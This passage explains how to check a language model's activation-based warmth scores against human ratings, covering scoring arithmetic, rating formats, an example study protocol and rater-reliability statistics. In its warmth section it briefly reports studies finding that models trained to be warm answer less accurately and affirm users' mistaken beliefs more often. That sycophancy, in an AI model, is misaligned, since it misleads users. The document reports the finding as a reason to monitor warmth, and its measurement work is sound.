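# Checking a language model's internal trait signals against human ratings of its text

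## What is compared with what

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it runs, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers have found that simple arithmetic on these numbers gives a score meant to measure how strongly a text shows a trait such as warmth, empathy or anger. A program can compute this score for every reply without anyone having to read the replies. But warmth, as psychologists use the word, is something people perceive. To find out whether the score matches their perceptions, researchers have to ask people to rate the same texts and compare the ratings with the score.

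### From a text to a score

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (thousands of them in most current models), which a series of processing stages, called layers, revises based on the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. A reply of 50 tokens in a model with 30 layers therefore has 1,500 activations, so scoring the reply with a single number requires choosing a layer and a way to combine the tokens. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, averages over all the tokens of a response. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built an interface that shows people what personality to expect from a chatbot they are designing. They scored each chatbot from a single token, the last one of its system prompt (the standing instructions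 it receives before any conversation).

A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A trait direction is a vector in that space meant to point from the absence of a trait to its presence. The approach assumes that models represent traits by linear patterns in their activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) obtain a warmth direction in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for examples without warmth from the average for examples with it.

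Projection turns an activation into a score along the direction. Write h for the activation, v for the trait direction and |v| for the length of v. The internal trait score is then

s = h·v/|v|

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of v. In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, the warmth direction might be v = (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A reply with the activation h = (4, 1, 3) has the dot product 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 and scores 15/3 = 5. A reply with h = (−3, 8, 2) has the dot product −6 + 8 + 4 = 6 and scores only 2, although its activation is longer (about 8.8 against 5.1). Most of that length lies at right angles to v and does not affect the score. Dividing by |v| keeps the length of v from affecting the score. If v were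 (4, 2, 4), the reply with h = (4, 1, 3) would still score 5.

The score has no natural unit, and zero does not necessarily mean "neutral", so researchers rescale it in different ways. Karny and colleagues divided it by the most extreme scores they could produce with prompts written for that purpose, which put every trait on a scale from −1 to 1. Ogasawara and colleagues set −1 to the average score of examples without the trait and 1 to the average score of examples with it. The same reply can score 0.3 on one scale and 0.8 on the other.

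A probe, which does a similar job, is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label or a rating from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A projection uses nearly the same arithmetic but gets its weights differently. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained probes to predict whether the writer of a message to a chatbot comes across as warm or cold. The probes gave the expected answer for 80 to 90% of messages.

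### Warmth, and why a developer would measure it

In psychology, the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues put forward in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, describes people's impressions of others by two dimensions, warmth and competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, explains that warmth is about whether the other person means well or ill, and competence is about whether that person can act on the intention. Fiske and colleagues list friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy under competence. Many stereotypes pair high warmth with low competence, and the groups they describe attract pity, while groups that seem competent but cold attract envy.

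*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Because this definition depends on what readers infer, human ratings are the natural standard for any automated warmth score. That standard is a little imprecise, though, because warmth covers more than one trait. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* splits it into morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) and sociability (open, friendly, likeable). A reader may find a flattering reply both friendly and insincere, so two careful raters can disagree about its warmth without either being wrong.

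Developers have practical reasons to want a warmth signal. Companies now train chatbots to be warm, and people use them for advice, therapy and companionship. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to write more warmly, the probability of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of questions with checkable answers, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, a form of sycophancy. The developer of a counselling service might therefore want to track warmth from reply to reply and keep it within limits. An internal score can cover every reply, while human readers can rate only hundreds or perhaps thousands.

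Raising a trait score is only useful if users notice a corresponding change in the replies. Otherwise, a developer may spend months raising the score without changing how the replies read. Ogasawara and colleagues also find that the directions for warmth and sycophancy are similar, so a "warmth" score may partly measure sycophancy.

### Four quantities under one name

A claim that a reply is "warm" may be based on any of four things. The requested trait is what the prompt told the model to show. The internal trait score comes from the model's activations. The LLM judge's score comes from a language model, often a different one, prompted to rate the text. The human trait rating comes from people who read the text.

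The warmth a chatbot is instructed to show can differ widely from the warmth of its reply, as in this invented case. A company instructs its chatbot to be as warm as possible, level 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A customer writes that her dog died last week and asks how to cancel its insurance. The chatbot replies: "I'm so sorry for your loss! To cancel, log in, open 'My cover' and choose 'End policy'. Refunds take up to ten working days. Is there anything else I can help you with today?"

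| Quantity | Source | Invented value | On a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested trait | The company's instruction | Level 5 of 1 to 5 | 100 |
| Internal trait score | Projection, averaged over the reply's tokens | 2.1, where the company's replies range from 1 to 3 | 55 |
| LLM judge's score | A second model with a scoring guide | 85 of 100 | 85 |
| Human trait rating | Average of twenty readers, scale of 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 30 |

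Each value has a plausible cause. The internal average may be near the middle because most of the tokens concern menus and refunds. The judge's scoring guide mentions sympathy and courtesy, and the reply contains both. The twenty readers take the condolence for a stock phrase, and the cheerful closing question worsens their impression. The last column uses a common scale for convenience, and the 55 would change if the company's coldest reply had been colder.

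### Correlation, reliability and validity

To check whether two of these quantities agree in general, researchers collect many replies and compute a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set that can be predicted from the other with a straight line. Correlation ignores differences in level and unit, so if three replies have internal scores of 1, 2 and 3 and human ratings of 4, 5 and 6, r is 1 even though no score equals its rating.

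Reliability and validity are two further terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. A measure is reliable if it has little random error, so that repeating it gives much the same result. It is valid if it captures what its users claim it captures. Counting exclamation marks, for example, would be a perfectly reliable way to measure warmth, since every recount gives the same number, but not a very valid one. Reliability also matters for human ratings. If twenty readers give the same reply widely different ratings, their average is partly noise, which limits how well any internal score can correlate with it.

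### What each comparison can establish

The easiest comparison is between the internal trait score and the requested trait, because researchers already know what they asked for. Karny and colleagues had a language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of strength, and scored them. The score rose with the strength of the instruction for most traits, with R² between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. These results don't show how the replies read, especially as the activations came from the instruction itself. A prompt that asks for "compassion and genuine care" is full of compassionate words whatever the chatbot goes on to write. The 80 to 90% that Deas and McKeown report for their warmth probes has a similar limit, because they had models write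 messages in the voice of, say, a friendly or a vicious user, and scored the probes on recovering that requested trait.

Comparing the requested trait with human ratings shows whether readers notice what the prompt asked for. Deas and McKeown tested this by showing four annotators pairs of messages, one from a warm request and one from a cold request, and asking which was warmer. The annotators' choices matched the requests with a Cohen's κ of 0.75 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This supports using requests as labels when the contrast is stark, but gives weaker support for using them to label smaller differences.

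In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, crossed with three levels of competence, and had users rate it on scales of 1 to 7. As intended, perceived warmth rose by 1.75 points from minimal to medium requested warmth and by another 1.08 from medium to maximal. But raising the requested *competence* from minimal to medium also raised perceived warmth, by 1.1 points. Perceived warmth also varied by topic, averaging 4.37 among users who talked about relationships or lifestyle and 3.80 among those who talked about biology or history. Using the requested warmth level in place of ratings would miss both effects.

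An LLM judge is a quicker way to check whether the model followed the request. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes directions for 240 traits, each built from prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only traits for which enough prompt pairs produced a gap of at least 50 points. This removes instructions that the model ignored, but it cannot show that people would have noticed the difference. Karny and colleagues, who also filtered responses with a judge, acknowledge that automated ratings may not fully reflect human judgement.

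Agreement between the internal score and a judge model's score is easy to overrate. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two scores separate symbols, a distinction worth keeping even though both run from 0 to 100. Both scores come from language models, and both might be high for a stock condolence that readers find unmoving. If the judge also selected the texts that researchers used to build the direction, some of the agreement results from that selection. Comparing the judge with human readers can show how far it can replace them, but this doesn't test the internal score because it involves no activations.

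The remaining comparison, between the internal trait score and human ratings, is the one the developer needs. The user study by Karny and colleagues comes close to making it. Eighty people wrote system prompts for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how empathetic it would be. Their predictions correlated with the internal empathy score at r = 0.68 but were clearly too high on average. The researchers acknowledge that their rescaling of the answers may have caused part of this overestimate. Participants also made their predictions before the chatbot had written anything, so the correlation reflects what they expected. A direct test would have people rate the same replies that supply the activations.

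Even a high correlation from such a test would leave some doubt about what the score measures. *Relations of social cognition with affective states* links perceived warmth to how positive an impression is, so a score that only tracked cheerful wording could correlate well with warmth ratings. The correlation also would not show whether the model uses the direction when it writes.

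## Designing the rating task

People's ratings of replies depend on the question researchers ask, the format of the answers, which replies are in the set and who the readers are. Researchers have to settle all of this before they collect any ratings. A vague question can make the ratings too noisy to show that an internal score is good, and a badly chosen set of replies can make a poor score look excellent.

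### What to ask

Readers can answer at least three questions about the warmth of a reply. "How warm is this reply?" is about the trait the text expresses, "How cared for would you feel if you received it?" about the feeling it produces, and "How warm would most people find it?" about other readers. Someone who dislikes condolences from companies might answer 5, 2 and 5 for the insurer's reply to the woman whose dog died.

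The emotion a text expresses and the emotion it evokes differ most clearly when readers have a stake in the subject. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, give the example of a report that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final. The journalist may express no emotion, yet Italian and French readers will react strongly. To compare the two perspectives, Buechel and Hahn had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) rate about 10,000 English sentences for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). In one task, workers rated the writer's emotion, and in the other, the emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. Each scale ran from 1 to 5, and each sentence received five ratings per scale in each task.

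Ratings of the reader's emotion lay significantly further from the neutral midpoint than ratings of the writer's. They were also a little more consistent. A rater's valence ratings correlated with the average of all raters at 0.74 on the reader task and 0.70 on the writer task. The gaps for arousal and dominance were smaller and not statistically significant. However, raters differed from the average valence rating by more scale points on the reader task (0.35) than on the writer task (0.30). Both results may come from the wider spread of the reader ratings, which leaves more room for disagreement in points but also tends to raise correlations. Buechel and Hahn found that where the two tasks gave equally emotional ratings, raters disagreed equally on average. They recommend the reader's perspective, but a 0.04 gain in correlation is too small to justify asking about the reader if the researcher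 wants to know what a text expresses.

The question raters answer about warmth should match the definition of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues define it by the positive intent that users infer, so a suitable question is "How warm does the writer of this reply seem towards the person who sent the message?" A counselling service that also wants to know whether its clients feel comforted needs a second question, and should keep the two sets of answers separate. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated emotions in a model's text, and the instructions similarly stressed the emotion the text conveyed over the emotion it stirred in the reader.

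Deas and McKeown asked raters about other people's views to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, told people rating single words to "Select the options that most English speakers will agree with." Such wording probably makes raters more consistent, since everyone is guessing at the same consensus, but it can hide real disagreement. If a third of raters find a cheerful closing line grating but guess that most people would like it, the average rating will be high and the raters will seem to agree.

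The question also has to say whose warmth to rate. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, collected warmth ratings for 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a person or group mentioned in it. Their raters judged how warm the target seems as portrayed in the post, rather than how warm the post itself is. These can differ when, for example, a chatbot describes a user's former husband as cruel in a reply that is very warm towards the user. If the question asked only about "warmth in this text", some readers would rate the husband's warmth instead of the chatbot's.

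Ayesh and colleagues had raters judge trust and sociability, the two parts of warmth, separately. *Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) makes the same split for more than 26,000 English words. The two ratings can differ. One post in the Ayesh dataset asks believers in God to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only", and its ratings for religious people are neutral on trust and at the bottom of the scale on sociability. A study of chatbot warmth can add questions about friendliness and sincerity if the researchers expect the two to diverge. It should not copy the Ayesh scale's use of 0, which could mean that the target was neutral, that the question did not apply or that the post gave no information. A separate "cannot tell" box keeps the last two cases out of the average.

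Good instructions also tell readers what to ignore. The arousal instructions for Mohammad's 2025 lexicon warn that the task is not about sentiment and give examples, such as a flower (positive and inactive) and a murderer (negative and active). For warmth, equivalent examples would be a friendly reply with a wrong answer and a curt reply with a right one.

### How answers become scores

With a rating scale, each reader gives a reply a number, and the reply's score is the average. The method is simple and gives an absolute level, so a researcher can see that a whole set of replies is colder than neutral. But people use scales differently, and the same person uses a scale differently at different times. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people rate words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive) and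 showed them 180 of the terms twice. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer intervals.

Pairwise choice avoids the problem by asking only which of two replies is warmer. The standard way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice between them. For replies A and B with scores a and b,

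P(a reader picks A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

Two replies with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being picked. Suppose 20 readers compare A with B and 15 pick A. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3, so the model sets the difference between their scores, a − b, to the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. Another 20 readers compare B with C and 12 pick B, so b − c is the logarithm of 12/8, or 0.41. Only differences matter, so c can be set to 0, which makes b 0.41 and a 1.50. The model then predicts that readers should prefer A to C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. With many pairs, no set of scores will match all the choices exactly, so a program finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A reply that wins every comparison has no finite best score unless the program constrains the scores. Because scores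 are relative, a set of uniformly cold replies can also produce the same scores as a set of uniformly warm ones.

In best-worst scaling, readers see several replies, usually four, and pick the warmest and the coldest. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, if A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown. A reply's score is usually the share of judgements in which readers picked it as warmest minus the share in which they picked it as coldest. For example, if a reply appears in eight sets and three readers judge each set, it receives 24 judgements. If readers pick it as warmest 9 times and coldest 3 times, its score is 9/24 − 3/24 = 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

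The formats require very different amounts of reading time. The table is based on 200 replies of 60 words each and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, and excludes the time needed to answer.

| Format | Judgements | Replies read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, ten readers per reply | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8 hours |
| Every possible pair, one reader each | 19,900 | 39,800 | 166 hours |
| Each reply against ten others, three readers per pair | 3,000 | 6,000 | 25 hours |
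| Best and worst of four, 400 sets, three readers per set | 1,200 | 4,800 | 20 hours |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the reliability of best-worst scaling and a rating scale. They collected the same number of judgements in each format, about 64,000, for 3,207 terms. To measure reliability, they randomly split each format's judgements into two halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was far larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the figures were 0.79 and 0.17. A reply that combines a condolence with refund instructions may be similarly hard to place on a scale.

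Best-worst scaling also reached 0.95 with only 30% as many judgements, but it required more reading. The rating scale needed ten judgements per term, each of one term. Best-worst scaling needed three per term, each of four terms, so its raters read 12 terms for every 10 read by raters using the rating scale. This hardly matters with single words, but with whole replies, reading takes up most of the time, so best-worst scaling may not be any faster.

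### How Mohammad rated the words of NRC-VAD

The NRC-VAD lexicon gives human scores for the valence, arousal and dominance of English words, which researchers use as a standard for checking a model's internal scores. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) projected a model's activations for 44,728 words onto directions for valence and arousal. The projections correlated with the human scores at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

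*Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the first version. A program arranged 20,007 words into 40,014 random sets of four, so that each word appeared in eight sets. For valence, raters chose the word most associated with "happiness / pleasure / positiveness" and several similar terms, and the word least associated with them. At least six people judged each set, which gave every word at least 48 judgements per dimension. About a thousand people worked on each dimension, and they supplied 778,085 pairs of answers across all three.

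To catch careless raters, Mohammad answered about 2% of the questions in advance and mixed them in with the rest. Anyone who got one wrong was notified immediately. If a rater's accuracy on these questions fell below 80%, he stopped them from continuing and discarded all their answers. The final scores are best-minus-worst scores rescaled from 0 to 1. "Love" has a valence of 1.000 and "toxic" 0.008, while "abduction" has an arousal of 0.990 and "siesta" 0.046.

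An earlier lexicon by Warriner and colleagues covers 13,915 of the same words. Its scores correlate with Mohammad's at 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance. Warriner's raters used a scale from 1 to 9. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reproduces their instructions, which asked them to rate how they felt while reading each word. Their valence and dominance scores correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same words in Mohammad's lexicon, and Mohammad suspects that Warriner's raters did not fully understand the difference between the two dimensions. Because the two studies differed in both question and format, comparing them cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in scores.

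In 2025 Mohammad added about 35,000 words and phrases and switched to a seven-point rating scale. Each point had its own label, from "very negative feelings" to "very positive feelings" for valence. He requested nine raters per term. Split-half reliability was 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance, higher than the 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 from best-worst scaling in 2018. These results show that a rating scale with clear labels, worked examples and frequent checks can be very reliable, but they don't overturn the direct comparison of 2017 because the terms were different. For whole replies, a seven-point scale is a sensible default, and researchers can add comparisons where they need to separate replies that are close together.

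### Which replies to rate

The rating set needs plenty of replies in the middle of the warmth range, not only ones a model wrote under instructions to be very warm or very cold. Raters will agree about the extremes, but a set made up only of extremes makes almost any score look good. Suppose half of 100 replies have warmth ratings around 2 and half around 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. A score that is 0 for every cold reply and 1 for every warm one correlates with the ratings at 0.97, even though it misses all differences in warmth within each half. The high correlation therefore doesn't show whether a developer could use the score to track small changes in warmth.

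The range of ratings depends largely on where the texts come from. Ayesh and colleagues took most of their posts from a collection about American political controversies, and 62% of the average sociability ratings fell in the low band, 33% in the high band and 5% in the neutral band. Replies from commercial chatbots probably skew towards high ratings, since companies train them to be pleasant. Researchers can detect such a skew with a short pilot before they spend most of their budget.

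Prompts that request intermediate levels of warmth help to fill the middle of the range, but at least half of the replies should come from the chatbot's ordinary instructions, with no mention of warmth. The developer will score replies like these in practice. Instructions to be warm may also leave traces in a model's activations that are absent when it writes warm replies without them. If every warm reply in the study follows such an instruction, an internal score could match the human ratings by detecting the instruction.

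Topic should also be controlled, since perceived warmth varied with it in the study by Kadambi and colleagues. If all the warm replies are about grief and all the cold ones about invoices, a score that detects the topic will correlate with warmth. Collecting several replies of different warmth to each user message avoids this problem. *EmoBank* draws on seven kinds of writing, including news headlines, fiction, letters and travel guides, partly because earlier collections relied heavily on social media and reviews.

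Length can also mislead, because a longer reply has more room for sympathy and may shift an average over tokens. The task should therefore include short and long replies at every level of warmth. Readers should see the user's message along with the reply, because "You can always get another one" is an ordinary answer to a message about a broken mug and a cruel one to a message about a pet that died. The activations should come from the reply in that same context.

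Ratings of single words cannot replace ratings of the model's text, even when they are as reliable as Mohammad's. Sun and colleagues attribute their weak result for arousal to its dependence on a situation, which an isolated word does not supply. Warmth depends on context in much the same way, since "sorry" can begin a condolence or a refusal.

### The readers

Researchers usually recruit readers through online platforms and screen them for fluency and past performance. Ayesh and colleagues required fluent English and an approval rate above 99% on earlier tasks, and paid $16 to $22 an hour. They also inserted instructions such as "Please assign a + 3 score" to catch people who were not reading. Diallo and colleagues first asked candidates to rate the emotions in five passages about emotional events, and admitted only those who identified the main emotion in at least three.

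Careless answers are common enough to matter. Buechel and Hahn found that the lowest possible rating on all three scales kept recurring, although this combination was improbable. They attributed it mainly to fraud and discarded all such ratings, about 10% of the total, reasoning that losing a few honest ratings would do less harm than keeping the false ones.

Attention checks with a "correct" answer are harder to justify for warmth than for spelling. If a researcher excludes raters for calling a polite refusal cold, the remaining raters will be those who share the researcher's taste, and their agreement will be partly artificial. The replies used as checks should be so plainly warm or cold that only inattention could explain a wrong answer, and raters should pass if they choose the right side of the scale.

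Anchors give readers a common idea of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad supplied example words for the two ends and the middle of their scale. For warmth, three example replies can mark the same points. Readers can then rate a few practice replies and get feedback. The feedback should explain the question, for example by pointing out that a correct answer is not necessarily warm, and should stop once the real ratings begin.

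Readers should not know which instruction produced a reply, which model wrote it or what its internal score is, because knowing may lead them to find the warmth they expect. Each reader should also see the replies in a different random order. A neutral reply tends to look cold after three effusive ones, and attention fades over an hour. If the order were fixed, these effects would fall on the same replies every time and distort their averages. Random ordering spreads the effects across all the replies, so they add only noise.

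The choice of readers matters most when groups differ in their judgements. In Mohammad's 2018 study, people over 35 were more consistent than younger people. Men agreed with one another more than women did about valence and dominance, while women agreed more about arousal. Deas and McKeown used four researchers in language technology, who are easy to train but know what chatbot prose looks like. A counselling service needs readers who resemble its clients, and the number it needs depends on how much they agree.

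### Telling readers that an AI wrote the reply

Readers also react to what they know or guess about the author. Diallo and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people could find a model's output empathic depending on how the researchers presented it and whom they named as its source. A source label shown only to readers can change their ratings but not the internal score, which is computed from the reply's activations. The label can therefore change how closely the score and ratings agree without any change to the text.

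Labeling replies as "AI-written" can change how well warmth ratings correlate with the internal score, depending on how the label affects the ratings. If it lowers every rating by half a point, the correlation does not change. But readers may discount a machine's sympathy more than its practical help. Suppose that, without a label, a sympathetic reply averages 6 and a practical one 5, and that the label lowers the first by 1.5 points and leaves the second unchanged. Readers now rate the practical reply as warmer, so an internal score that agreed with the unlabeled ranking will disagree with the labeled one.

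All readers in the main study should receive the same information about the author, matching what real users will have. People who write to a chatbot normally know that it is one, so the study should label the replies as a chatbot's. Without the label, some readers would recognise the style and others wouldn't, so beliefs about the author would still affect the ratings. To measure the label's effect, researchers can randomly assign readers to see the same replies with or without it, then check whether the average ratings shift and whether the replies rank differently. A third group, led to believe wrongly that a person wrote the replies, would make the comparison clearer, but this deception requires ethical review and an explanation to the readers afterwards.

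### An example protocol for warmth

This design suits the counselling service that wants to check a warmth score for its chatbot. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Replies.** Collect 60 user messages, ten on each of six topics: bereavement, relationships, health worries, money, account problems and general knowledge. Generate four replies to each, two under the service's ordinary instructions and two under instructions that request a level of warmth. Rotate four levels (very cold, slightly cold, slightly warm and very warm) so that each occurs 30 times. This gives 240 replies, half of them ordinary. In every group, keep half short (30 to 60 words) and half longer (100 to 150). Generate spare replies and choose among them by length alone. Save the activations for each reply.

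2. **Question.** Show the user's message and the reply, and ask: "How warm does the writer of this reply seem towards the person who sent the message?" Use a scale of 1 (very cold) to 7 (very warm), with 4 as "neither warm nor cold" and a separate box for "cannot tell". Explain that warmth means seeming friendly and well-meaning, and that a warm reply may still be wrong or unhelpful.

3. **Pilot.** Have 20 people rate 40 other replies. Choose three anchors from these, one near each end of the scale and one near the middle, on which the raters largely agreed. Also choose six check replies, three plainly warm and three plainly cold.

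4. **Main ratings.** Use 60 readers who resemble the service's clients and have no part in the project. Tell them all that an AI chatbot wrote the replies. Each reader rates 40 of the 240 replies, the six check replies, and four of the 40 again near the end, as a test of consistency. Exclude anyone who puts fewer than five of the six check replies on the correct side of 4, counting a rating of exactly 4 as a miss. Someone choosing points on the scale at random would pass this test about 6% of the time.

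5. **Assignment and order.** For every six readers, have a program divide the 240 replies afresh into six lists of 40, with no two replies to the same message in one list. Ten such rounds give each reply ten ratings, 2,400 in all. Shuffle each list, and give a replacement reader the list of the person they replace.

6. **Label comparison.** Assign another 15 readers at random to a version that does not mention who wrote the replies. Use 60 of the 240 replies, one per message and half of them ordinary. Each reader rates 40, so each reply again receives ten ratings.

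7. **Best and worst.** Have 30 further readers each see 20 of the messages with all four replies, and pick the warmest and the coldest reply to each. Ten readers then judge every message. Compute best-minus-worst scores, and use them only to compare replies to the same message, because readers never compared replies to different messages.

8. **Time and cost.** The rating sessions should take about 40 minutes and the best-worst sessions about 45. At 18 dollars an hour, the 105 readers in steps 4, 6 and 7 cost about 1,300 dollars. Diallo and colleagues excluded 37 of 227 participants, or 16%. At that rate the service should recruit about 125 people and expect to pay them around 1,550 dollars, plus the cost of the pilot and the platform's fees.

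9. **Records.** Write down the exclusion rules before collecting any ratings. Average the ten main ratings of each reply to obtain its human trait rating, but keep every individual rating with a code for the reader, the position in the list and the time taken. Whoever decides on exclusions should not see the internal scores until the ratings are final.

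## How consistent the raters are and how many are needed

Ten people who read the same reply will rarely all give it the same warmth rating. Some of the variation is accidental, as when a reader skims the text or clicks the wrong point on the scale. Some comes from readers who rate everything highly, and some from real disagreement about the reply. A researcher who has kept the individual ratings can estimate how much each source contributes and work out how many readers a reply needs.

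### Where the spread comes from

Suppose that every reader rates every text. Each rating is then a sum of five terms:

rating = overall mean + text + rater + text-by-rater + residual

The text term is how much warmer or colder than average a reply seems to readers in general. The rater term is how generously one reader rates across all replies. The text-by-rater term is that reader's particular reaction to one reply, such as a dislike of condolences from companies. The residual is whatever would change if the same reader rated the same reply again.

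If the terms are uncorrelated, the total variance of the ratings is the sum of their variances, T (text), R (rater), I (the text-by-rater interaction) and E (residual error). When each reader rates each text only once, we can estimate only the sum of I and E, because one rating isn't enough to tell a reader's lasting reaction to a text from a momentary one.

Repeated ratings separate the residual variance, E, from the other sources of variance. In the warmth protocol above, 60 readers each rate four replies a second time, which gives 240 pairs of ratings. Two ratings of the same reply by the same reader differ only through the residual, so half the average squared difference within pairs estimates E. If the average squared difference is 0.8, the estimate is 0.4. The estimate will be too low if readers remember their first answer.

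### The ICC for one reader and for an average

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between texts. Shrout and Fleiss set out six forms of it in *Intraclass correlations* (1979). Two of them suit readers who are a random sample of possible readers and who all rate the same texts:

ICC(2,1) = T/(T + R + I + E)

ICC(2,k) = T/(T + (R + I + E)/k)

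The 2 in ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) is Shrout and Fleiss's number for this design. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of a single reader's rating, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k readers' ratings. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, so the formula for ICC(2,k) has the smaller denominator. Other forms treat the raters as fixed, meaning that they are the only raters of interest. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that this is seldom if ever right, since a repeat of the study would normally use different people.

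Here are invented ratings of five replies by three readers, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Reply | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The calculation needs three "mean squares", for which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the formulas.

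- **Between replies.** The reply averages differ from the overall mean of 4 by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares add up to 10. Multiplying by the three readers and dividing by 5 − 1 gives 7.5.
- **Between readers.** The reader averages differ from 4 by −1, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the five replies and dividing by 3 − 1 gives 5.
- **Error.** From each rating, subtract the reply's average and the reader's average, then add 4. For reader A and reply 1 this gives 2 − 2 − 3 + 4 = 1. The squares of all 15 results add up to 6. Dividing by (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives 0.75.

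These give the variances: T is (7.5 − 0.75)/3 = 2.25, R is (5 − 0.75)/5 = 0.85, and I and E together are 0.75. So ICC(2,1) is 2.25/3.85 = 0.58, and the ICC for the average of the three readers is 2.25/(2.25 + 1.60/3) = 0.81. Five replies are far too few for a dependable estimate, but a program does the same arithmetic on 240 replies.

### Agreement in level and agreement in order

Reader C's ratings average two points higher than reader A's. Both forms of the ICC above treat this difference as error because they measure agreement in absolute level. If only the order and spacing of the replies matter, constant differences between readers are harmless, and R can be left out of the formula. This gives a consistency ICC, which is 2.25/3.00 = 0.75 for one reader and 2.25/2.50 = 0.90 for three.

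Consistency is the right measure when ratings will be correlated with an internal score, because a correlation ignores differences in level. A counselling service that wants its chatbot's average rating to stay above 4 needs agreement, because a panel of generous readers would rate even a cold chatbot above 4. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both measures when they differ. To check whether the difference could be chance, they divide the mean square between readers by the error mean square. In the example the ratio is 5/0.75 = 6.7, and a ratio that large would occur about 2% of the time if the readers were equally generous.

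A complication arises when readers rate different sets of replies. In the warmth protocol each reader sees 40 of the 240 replies, and two replies share on average only 1.6 of their ten readers. One reply may have drawn a more generous group than another, which can change their order. For such incomplete designs, ten Hove and colleagues define the error in the order of averaged ratings as

qR + (I + E)/k

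where q is 0 if all the texts share the same readers and 1/k if no two texts share any. For the protocol, q comes to about 0.084, close to its maximum of 0.1, so most of the variation in generosity remains in the averages. Subtracting each reader's own average from their ratings, and adding back the overall mean, removes most of it. This is fair because chance decided which replies each reader saw.

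### Kappa and alpha

The ICC assumes that ratings are numbers. If two readers instead sort replies into categories such as "warm" and "not warm", researchers usually report Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

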